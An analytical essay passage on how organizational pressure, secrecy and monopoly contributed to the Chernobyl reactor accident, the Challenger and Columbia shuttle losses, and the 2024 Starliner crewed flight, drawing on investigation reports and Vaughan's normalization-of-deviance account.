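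The fault in the rods became known at the end of 1983, when physicists measured it directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It recommended redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely.

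In February 1984 NIKIET told the other organizations and every RBMK station that it intended to let operators fully withdraw at most 150 control rods and require the rest to stay at least half a meter inside the core. NIKIET never imposed this limit, and the stations did not add it to their instructions. Steinberg's commission later calculated that even this limit would have allowed the reactivity margin to fall to between three and five rods. In 1977 NIKIET had proposed a better remedy, pushing short rods up from below whenever the emergency system operated, but most units, including Chernobyl's unit 4, never adopted it.

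Accounts differ on how much the operators knew. Malko writes that they knew about the rod fault and had their own name for it, the "end-rods effect". Steinberg's commission insists that they did not know that the emergency system itself depended on the margin. Both may be right, because the effect appeared only occasionally, and an operator who had seen a brief rise in power during a shutdown could still assume that the rods would soon overcome it. NIKIET also misunderstood the effect. According to Malko, it believed that the rise could occur only when most of the power was in the lower half of the core, but just before the accident most of it was in the upper half.

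The IAEA found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. This resembles normalization of deviance, since RBMKs ran for years with known faults and did not explode. But the NASA engineers Vaughan studied analyzed each fault and convinced themselves that it was acceptable. Nobody seems to have fully analyzed the RBMK's control rods, and the organizations that knew about the problem left it to others to act.

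### The test that should have come first

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the RBMK's pumps ran on electricity. If the outside supply failed, diesel generators would start, but Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016) notes that they took more than 60 seconds to reach full speed. NIKIET had proposed covering part of this gap with the station's turbine, which would keep spinning for a while after its steam supply stopped and could power some of the pumps.

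The design relied on this idea before anyone had shown that it worked. A trial on Chernobyl's unit 3 in 1982 failed because the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. The station put unit 4 into service in December 1983 without the test, which should have been part of the start-up program. Soviet managers had to meet their annual targets by the end of December, which probably explains why they did not wait. Engineers tried improved equipment in 1984 and 1985, then planned another test for April 1986, when unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance.

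The operators began lowering the power early on 25 April, and by about 4 a.m. the reactor was at half power. At reduced power, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, so the operators had to withdraw control rods to keep the reactor going. At 7:10 a.m. the computer calculated a reactivity margin of 13.2 rods. This was below the level at which the rules required a shutdown, but the reactor stayed on. The figure was unreliable because the calculation had left out 12 automatic rods.

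At 2 p.m. the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to keep generating, because the region was short of power. The grid had no easy alternative to Chernobyl, and the test had to wait nine hours. The delay pushed the test into the night and, as Malko notes, onto another shift. It did not itself use up the reactivity margin, which had recovered to 26 rods when the controller released the unit at 11:10 p.m.

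At 12:28 a.m. the operator was switching from one automatic control system to another when the power dropped almost to zero. The cause remains uncertain. He raised the power to 200 megawatts of heat, about 6% of full power, but could not reach the 700 that the test plan called for. By then xenon was absorbing so many neutrons that he had to withdraw most of the control rods. The staff decided to run the test anyway and switched on two extra pumps, as planned. With so much water flowing and so little heat to boil it, the water entered the core only about three degrees below boiling point. A small rise in power could therefore fill the lower part of the core with steam.

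The test began at 1:23:04, when the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, but the reactor remained steady for 36 seconds. Then, with a margin of only about eight rods, the operator pressed the AZ-5 emergency shutdown button. Steinberg's commission could not establish why he did so. In his later interview, Steinberg said the test was over and the operator was following an order to shut the reactor down, which was the normal use of the button.

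Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising dangerously fast. Most likely, the rods increased the power in the lower part of the core, fuel there broke up and burst its channels, and the resulting steam drove the power higher. Soviet institutes calculated that the power reached several tens of times its starting level within about five seconds, while Steinberg has spoken of nearly a thousand times. The space around the core could withstand about two channels failing at once. More than that broke, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-ton cover plate and tore the remaining channels apart. In the log entry for 1:24, the operator recorded severe shocks and wrote that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

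### Two verdicts on the operators

In August 1986 Valery Legasov, a senior Soviet scientist, led a delegation to the IAEA's meeting in Vienna. The Soviet report blamed the accident on an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. It also acknowledged the steam effect and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, published just before the meeting, promised changes to the remaining reactors. But the delegation did not reveal that the rods could add reactivity. The IAEA's summary report, INSAG-1, accepted most of the Soviet account.

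On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design, rather than its operators, had caused the accident. He repeated this to the country's leaders on 9 May. That month, a government commission blamed both ministries and the inspectorate as well as the station's managers. According to Chornobyl NPP's account, the public heard only that the managers were blamed. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a scientific council that reduced the causes to staff errors. He was judging work he had been responsible for, since his institute had been in charge of the reactor's physics.

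Steinberg suspects that the weapons ministry persuaded the government to hide the causes to save the industry's reputation. A court later convicted six Chernobyl employees of criminal negligence. According to Schmid's *Producing Power*, they had blamed the design in their defense.

Foreign analysts helped to discredit the official account. Some tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures, had difficulty matching the power surge, and looked for an additional cause. This led them to the control rods, whose effect Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. Steinberg's commission began work in 1990. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give it the reactor's recorded data, so its members worked from radioactive papers in the Soviet Supreme Court's files from the criminal case.

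The IAEA's 1992 report, INSAG-7, withdrew several of the charges against the operators. At the time, no rule set a minimum power level or forbade running all eight pumps, and the operators were allowed to disconnect the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's approval. Procedures also required them, at such low power, to disable a device that would have stopped the reactor when the turbine shut down. Leaving it on might only have set off the explosion slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same control rods as the later emergency shutdown.

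INSAG-7 held the operators partly responsible. They had let the margin fall below the limit, even if they did not know how dangerous this was. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot rather than stopping to think, which the IAEA considered the most reprehensible of their actions. The IAEA also thought that leaving the emergency cooling off for so many hours showed how lightly the station treated its safety systems, though having it off did not affect the accident.

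Steinberg is more lenient. He had worked at the station and had reason to sympathize with its staff, but he is not the only source for the main technical finding. INSAG-7 also contains a separate report, signed by managers of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, that Steinberg says agrees with his in principle. According to Chornobyl NPP, NIKIET went further in 1993 and found that a burst pipe at low power, which the reactor was supposed to survive, could have destroyed an unmodified RBMK in much the same way. The reactor would therefore have been unsafe even with better operators, although the operators did create the conditions for this particular explosion.

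### How much was due to monopoly?

Steinberg blames the weapons ministry's arrogance on its "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition". The accident at Three Mile Island helps to separate these three kinds of immunity. American utilities could buy reactors from several competing manufacturers, and a government commission regulated them. Yet part of the core at Three Mile Island melted after the operators misunderstood what was happening. One of them, Edward Frederick, later argued that engineers must never leave an operator to face a situation the engineers have not analyzed, and the operators at Chernobyl could have made the same argument.

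Competition does not prevent bad instruments or incomplete analysis. But Three Mile Island did far less damage than Chernobyl, mainly because a thick steel vessel and a concrete building held in most of the radioactive material. The accident also led to far-reaching changes in American training and procedures. Soviet nuclear industry leaders announced that such an accident was impossible under socialism, and the IAEA found that they had not acted on the accident's lessons.

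Secrecy explains part of the difference. In *Chernobyl*, Shlyakhter and Wilson (1992) call the accident the inevitable outcome of bad design, management and communication, and argue that secrecy badly damaged Soviet safety. Their argument fits the Leningrad accident, whose real causes never reached the people who might have learned from them. It fits the rod fault less well, because NIKIET told every RBMK station about the fault in 1984 and nothing changed.

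A simple design mistake is not a sufficient explanation either. Soviet computers were poor, and adequate three-dimensional models of the core appeared only shortly before the accident, which excuses some of the early miscalculations. But Steinberg says that Igor Kurchatov, the founder of the Soviet nuclear program, had considered a reactor categorically unacceptable if its reaction sped up as steam formed, and an American textbook of 1975 described the danger plainly. The designers announced their main remedies less than a month and a half after the explosion, and several of these had been on paper for years.

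The planned economy gave everyone reasons to put off those remedies. Managers and operators earned rewards for meeting output plans. The stations were so important to the grid that NIKIET designed the emergency system to lower the power in a controlled way after most faults, rather than stop the reactor at once. Chornobyl NPP says that the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States to demonstrate that its nuclear plants were safe. However, Western companies also try to save money, and Schmid, quoted by Johnston, found expert hubris and mismanagement under other economic systems too.

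Events after 1986 suggest that the lack of a competitor was not the main obstacle to making the reactors safer. The government put the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants under a single new ministry, which made the monopoly more complete. Yet Lederman reports in *Nuclear Safety Aspects* that engineers corrected the most serious faults in every RBMK between 1987 and 1991. They added permanent absorbers, raised the enrichment of the fuel, removed the water below the rods and installed a faster shutdown system. A catastrophe and foreign scrutiny, rather than a competitor, had forced them to act.

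The Soviet program found the RBMK reactor's design faults several times before the accident, without the independent safety review that the IAEA thinks would surely have revealed them. But no one outside the two ministries could order the reactors shut down until engineers had fixed the faults. An inspector with that power would still have faced a hard choice, because by 1986 RBMKs supplied about half of Soviet nuclear electricity.

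## The Space Shuttle: Challenger and Columbia

By 1986 the United States depended on the Space Shuttle much as the Soviet Union depended on its RBMK reactors. The shuttle was a reusable winged spacecraft that took off attached to a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. NASA lost two shuttles, each with a crew of seven: *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 and *Columbia* on 1 February 2003. At the time of both accidents, the race to the Moon was long over and NASA had almost no rivals.

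### How uncontested was the shuttle?

The Shuttle was the only American vehicle that could carry people into space, and it used more than a quarter of NASA's budget, according to *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

Government policy also assigned most American satellite launches to the shuttle. On 4 July 1982, President Reagan declared it the primary launch system for military and civil government missions. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident under former Secretary of State William Rogers, begins its account of the crowded launch schedule with that policy.

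The shuttle did compete with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. NASA tried to win customers by charging less than a launch cost and by accommodating late changes of plan. When one customer asked to delay a Westar satellite, NASA rearranged the payloads of four flights. It never charged the penalties it was entitled to for such changes.

The shuttle's rivalry with Ariane ended in August 1986, when Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites. By *Columbia*'s last mission in 2003, the program therefore had even less competition than when *Challenger* was lost. If the rivalry had been the main reason for NASA's haste, the agency would be expected to have become more careful by then.

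### The booster joint

In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol to build the booster motors. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but that its low price outweighed everything else. NASA's selection officials thought the technical weaknesses were easy to correct. Competition on price therefore contributed to the design of the joint that later failed.

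Thiokol made each motor case in steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. The bottom rim of one segment fitted into a U-shaped groove in the top of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter inch thick, ran around the joint to keep hot gas inside, with the second as a backup to the first. A layer of putty protected them from the heat. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push on the putty and compress the air behind it, and that air would press the first O-ring into the gap and seal the joint.

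Thiokol expected the pressure in the motor to squeeze the joint tighter, but in a 1977 test the pressure bent the two sides of the joint apart, opening a gap of up to 0.052 inches in the first moments after ignition. To keep the joint sealed, the rubber O-rings had to spring out and follow the moving metal. Thiokol later concluded that the second O-ring could be relied on for only the first 170 thousandths of a second. After 330 thousandths, it had only a slight chance of sealing.

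NASA engineers were the first to object to the joint, which Thiokol thought was adequate. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted stronger memos in 1978 and 1979, and investigators found no reply to either.

In December 1982 Marshall finally accepted that the second O-ring might not work once the joint had opened, which meant that the failure of one O-ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, but headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission that headquarters approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Several managers still believed that the joint had a working backup in almost all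 cases.

### Damage on 14 flights

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but the Rogers Commission's records show damage on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last. In the table, "case joints" connect the motor's segments, and "nozzle joints" connect the motor to its exhaust nozzle. A case joint failed on *Challenger*. "Erosion" means gas ate away some of the rubber, and "blow-by" means gas got past the first O-ring.

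| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature (°F) | Case joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 70 | Erosion | None |
| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | 67 | None | Heat |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 57 | Erosion | Erosion |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 63 | Heat | Erosion |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 70 | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 53 | Erosion, blow-by | Blow-by |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 67 | None | Erosion |
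| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 75 | None | Erosion of both O-rings, blow-by |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 70 | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-F | Jul 1985 | 81 | None | Heat |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 76 | None | Erosion |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 75 | Blow-by | Erosion |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 76 | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 58 | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |

Nine other flights came back without damage, and the boosters from one sank before anyone could inspect them.

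Engineers accepted more O-ring damage as the damage grew. After flight 41-B, they calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. An O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a laboratory test, and they treated the difference as a safety margin. Then a nozzle joint on flight 51-B lost 0.171 inches of its first O-ring, and gas began to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a formal constraint on future launches, but he waived it for every flight that followed.

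Engineers attributed the damage on 51-B to a leak test that had missed a bad seal. Workers blew air between the two O-rings to check that they held. At low pressure, the putty could hide a leak, but at higher pressure the air blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the O-rings through them. As NASA raised the test pressure in two steps, the proportion of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the test was causing some of the damage, but kept the higher pressure to be sure that the first O-ring could seal. Perrow warned about this kind of trade-off, in which a safeguard creates a new way to fail.

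Cold made the problem worse. Flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C) and had the worst blow-by in a case joint up to then. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly found the grease between the O-rings black with soot. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

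In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice president that a case joint could fail and kill a crew. The next month, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was "most critical", but that the shuttle was safe to fly. Thiokol set up a task force to fix the joint. In an October report that began with the word "HELP!", Robert Ebeling, one of the managers involved, complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force.

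### Twenty-four flights a year

To be as cheap as NASA had promised, the shuttle had to fly often. Under one early plan, it would fly every week. In 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew two in 1981, three in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985, and planned 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have managed 15, because even nine had strained the system.

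NASA had put off buying spare parts to save money. To get *Challenger* ready, workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. Some contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, tired workers contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch. NASA held *Challenger*'s main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's boosters had new O-ring damage, but inspectors did not finish examining them until four days after the review.

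NASA also rearranged flights to please Congress, which funded it. In late 1985 it gave a seat on flight 61-C to Representative Bill Nelson, who chaired the House subcommittee on space. To make room, NASA moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer at the satellite maker Hughes, to the *Challenger* flight on which he died. One manager told the Commission that the "political aspects" of late changes outweighed his staff's objections.

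After the Challenger accident, rumors spread that the White House had pressed NASA to launch in time for Reagan's State of the Union address that evening, perhaps with a live link to the crew. The Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision, and all of them denied under oath that there was any outside pressure. It also found that nobody had planned such a link and NASA never scheduled one in the first 48 hours of a flight. Reagan had appointed the Commission, and sworn denials cannot rule out a private phone call. But no evidence supports the story, and the launch schedule would have put NASA under pressure even without White House involvement.

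### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight and still be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the discussion from testimony.

Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. NASA asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone pointed out that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any earlier flight.

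Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes.

In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again to explain the danger but gave up when they saw the managers were not listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol described the evidence as inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

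Lund later explained his change of mind to the Commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In every earlier review, NASA had made Thiokol show that its motors were ready. That night the burden of proof was reversed, and Lund did not notice until days later. Nobody could prove that the joint would fail, so those who wanted to delay the launch lost the argument.

The engineers had better evidence than they realized. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged case joints, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged case joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Those twenty include the flight whose boosters sank. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the chance of finding it on all four of the coldest flights would have been about one in 250. The higher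 leak-test pressure, which NASA had used on the case joints of all four, might explain part of the pattern. But among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, the chance would still have been only about one in 90. These odds somewhat overstate the case for cold, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results.

The officials with the final say on the launch were not told about this argument. Late that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to warn him that bad weather might delay the recovery of the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference, according to the Commission's chapter on the "silent safety program". The next morning, hot gas burned through the joint, which was at an estimated 31°F, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

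### Did Thiokol fear a second supplier?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". They had reason to worry about NASA, which had bought the motors only from Thiokol since 1973 but announced on 21 January 1986, a week before the accident, that it would seek a second supplier. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1986) reports that NASA was also negotiating to buy another 120 to 180 motors from Thiokol. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* reports that rival companies had been lobbying for a share of the work.

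The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* quoted a NASA official as saying that Thiokol's executives were "not pleased". But a Thiokol spokesman denied that the negotiations had affected the launch decision and estimated that a competitor would need at least five years to take any business. NASA had also promised Thiokol at least half of the motors in the first purchase open to competition. Mason testified that NASA's remarks during the teleconference had made little difference to him.

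Thiokol probably feared a second supplier, but there is no direct evidence that this fear decided its launch recommendation. The prospect of competition had also given the company a reason to fix the joint. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not find a solution quickly. GAO said more generally that a sole supplier may lack an incentive to correct safety problems. Competition might therefore have encouraged Thiokol to redesign the joint over several years, while also making it harder for the company to disappoint NASA on the night before the launch.

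### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The Rogers Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted rising risks because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission thought managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

If NASA's managers knew that launching Challenger was dangerous, they risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan argues that they did not know. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules under pressure. After studying NASA's records and the investigators' interviews, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that the rules and the engineers' own past judgments had made the O-ring damage on earlier flights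 seem acceptable.

The launch constraint shows why the two accounts differ. In the Commission's view, Mulloy had repeatedly set aside an order not to fly. Mulloy testified that a constraint required him to examine the problem before each flight and show that the latest damage was within previous experience, which he believed he had done. Boisjoly himself testified that some of the tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Vaughan also points out that NASA's engineers expected numerical evidence for arguments, so Boisjoly's warning looked weak to them, and those who rejected it thought they were being rigorous.

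Some of the evidence is harder to reconcile with good faith. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned cold was cut to a single page that did not mention it by the time it reached headquarters. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system even though nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had written the internal memo proposing this, testified that the request had come from Marshall. When the Commission asked why he had complied, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." But people can simplify bad news and tidy up records without believing that a crew is about to die. Vaughan's explanation is more convincing because many of the documents behind it date from before the accident, when nobody yet needed an excuse. It does not make the managers blameless, since they had the evidence to know better.

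Both accounts include production pressure. In one, it gives a gambler a reason to take a risk knowingly. In Vaughan's, it had become part of ordinary work at NASA, where engineers had to justify every delay and did not see the schedule as a threat to safety.

### What 24 successes could prove

Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 from working engineers to 1 in 100,000 from management, according to his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

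The flight record gave almost no support for such confidence. If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 11.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 24 successful flights therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12%.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger could not settle the disagreement between engineers and managers about the risk of losing a shuttle. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing those flights without a loss. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance was 99.98%. Success was likely under both estimates, so it was weak evidence for either. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' estimate from flights alone. The one failure was much stronger evidence, because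 under the managers' estimate the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights was only about 1 in 4,000.

Managers could also have looked at the failure records of other rockets. The safety officer at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. A crewed rocket with carefully made parts should do better than average, but a claim that it was several thousand times more reliable would have needed very strong evidence.

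### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after *Columbia* launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank near one of the struts that held the tank to the shuttle and hit the front edge of the left wing. Sixteen days later, as *Columbia* returned to Earth, hot air entered the damaged wing and melted its aluminum structure. The House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004) reprints the investigators' summary of the accident.

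NASA's original design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. But foam had hit it since the first flight in 1981, and the tank had lost foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable images. The shuttles came home with damaged heat-resistant tiles, technicians repaired the tiles, and managers began to treat foam as a maintenance problem. Vaughan had described the same process with the O-rings. In October 2002, a piece of foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster. Managers ordered a study but let flights continue without waiting for its results.

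Film of *Columbia*'s launch showed the strike the next day, but not what it had done to the wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit from military satellites or telescopes, and the mission's managers turned down or canceled every attempt. The managers wanted to know who had a formal requirement for the pictures, and the engineers had not gone through the official channel. As in 1986, the burden of proof fell on the people who were worried, because the managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, and the engineers needed the pictures to provide it.

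The engineers could estimate the damage quickly only with a computer model that its makers had tested on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. The results suggested deep damage to the tiles, but the engineers discounted them because they knew the model usually overestimated damage. Many managers also believed foam was too light to break the wing's hard carbon panels, and that nothing could be done if it had. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam weighing less than two pounds at such a panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. A NASA study found that if managers had learned of the hole early enough, another shuttle might have rescued the crew, though at considerable risk.

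### The deadline for Node 2

By 2003 the shuttle's main job was to build the International Space Station. NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. NASA would have had to fly ten missions in about sixteen months to meet that date, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to it.

The Node 2 date mattered because the station had run billions of dollars over budget, and in 2001 the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. If NASA could finish the core on time and within budget, it might win support for a larger station. Sean O'Keefe, who had overseen the station's costs at the White House budget office, became head of NASA at the end of that year and made the date a test of the agency's credibility. NASA's position resembled that of the hypothetical manager who launches early because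 she fears cancellation more than an accident, although the sponsor was threatening the station's future rather than the shuttle's.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the deadline artificial and the pressure it created intense. That pressure probably affected the decision not to pause flights over the foam loss in October 2002, because a pause would have used up the little spare time in the schedule. It explains less about the refusal to obtain pictures, which would have taken almost no time. It cannot explain why NASA had accepted foam strikes for twenty years before anyone set the deadline.

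### Why the reforms faded

After *Challenger*, NASA stopped flying for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint. It also moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to headquarters to prevent centers such as Marshall from keeping problems to themselves. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* explains that demand for shuttle launches fell because Reagan largely ended the shuttle's launches of private satellites and new rockets became available for military ones. By 1991 NASA had lowered its maximum planned rate to ten flights a year.

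The new safety office was a weaker reform. The Rogers Commission wanted it to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but each center kept a safety staff who reported to that center's director. So NASA still had no independent safety authority, unlike the Navy's reactor program, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised.

The end of the Cold War then removed the best argument for NASA's budget. During the decade before *Columbia*, the shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to pay for the space station. The agency cut staff and handed more work, including some safety oversight, to contractors. In 1996 it moved control of the program back to Houston. It also put off safety improvements because nobody knew how long the shuttle would keep flying.

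Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the shuttle flew 87 missions without losing a crew. In 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had cut the risk more than fivefold. But 87 successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the loss rate was below about 3.4%, or one in 30. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by the eve of the 2003 accident, the practices of 1986 "had returned", including schedule pressure, a silent safety program and too little concern about unexpected damage.

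This pattern fits Heimann's "cycles of failure". The reforms built into the hardware lasted best, and the redesigned boosters never failed. The changes that depended on people, money and authority were much easier to undo. Competition had little to do with their reversal, since NASA faced less of it in 2003 than in 1986. The federal government wanted a space station on a tight budget, and only the shuttle could finish building it.

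Seven months after the *Columbia* accident, Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Committee on Science, worried that NASA might already be "rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates" for its return to flight. NASA did not fly the shuttle again until July 2005.

### Two losses in 135 flights

The shuttle made its last flight in July 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. This rate is much closer to the 1 in 100 that Feynman heard from engineers than to management's figure, but the risk changed greatly over time. Near the end of the program, NASA's safety analysts used what they had learned since 1981 to estimate the risk in hindsight, at about one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones.

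These are model estimates rather than measurements, and analysts who already know about the O-rings and the foam can hardly avoid giving them weight. But if the early figure of one in ten per flight is right, even the engineers were too optimistic, and NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without losing a crew. Those 24 successes could not have revealed the danger, because they could rule out only risks above 12% per flight.

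## Starliner and Artemis II: NASA from 2010 to 2026

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA's astronauts had to rely on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. NASA turned to private companies for a replacement. It had begun paying companies to work on crew capsules in 2010, and in 2014 it hired two of them, Boeing and SpaceX, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier again. It kept only one capsule, Orion, for missions to the Moon.

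NASA's two crewed programs faced different kinds of competition. Two American companies were supposed to carry astronauts to the space station, and no other country was racing NASA to get there. Orion had no American substitute, but China was preparing its own Moon landing.

### Starliner's first crew

Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the summary of a mid-2026 audit by the agency's inspector general. Both contracts had fixed prices, so a company that needed extra tests had a financial reason to avoid them. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020, and the capsule had flown 12 crewed missions by the time of the audit. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022.

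Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, leaving it unable to move forward. Four of them recovered, which allowed it to dock. The flight was planned for eight to 14 days but lasted 93 while engineers tested thrusters on the ground.

In September NASA brought the capsule home empty. On the way down, one of the crew module's own thrusters failed. According to the investigators' report, anyone on board would have died if the remaining backup had failed too. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, describes the report in detail. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

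NASA published the 312-page report on 19 February 2026. It made 61 formal recommendations to address before the next crewed flight (Byrne, 2026, for NPR). NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, but also any accident causing more than $2 million in damage, so the label alone does not show how close the crew came to dying.

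### The pressure to keep two suppliers

The investigators found three root causes. NASA knew too little about the capsule because it had taken a hands-off approach, buying a service rather than a vehicle. Boeing's poor systems engineering left the thrusters operating in conditions Boeing had not tested them for. NASA's commercial crew program wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted greater risk.

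Jared Isaacman, who became head of NASA in December 2025, emphasized in NASA's announcement of the report that the agency had let its goal of having two suppliers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission.

NASA wanted a second supplier so that a problem with one would not stop its flights. But this gave managers a reason to keep Boeing in the program, which meant getting Starliner into service. Witnesses believed that managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". The pressure came from NASA's effort to preserve competition, not from Boeing hurrying to beat SpaceX, which had been flying astronauts for four years. It affected managers much as the threat of cancellation affects the hypothetical manager who launches too early.

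Starliner's thrusters are the clearest example. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that they might exceed their temperature limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the problem. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, a launch was scheduled within the next six months, which probably discouraged anyone from starting a long redesign.

While Starliner was at the station, some staff felt that NASA had to prove it was unsafe for the crew's return, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before *Challenger* launched. Interviewees also said that people shouted in meetings and that some presentations sounded like lobbying. One compared arguing against the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill".

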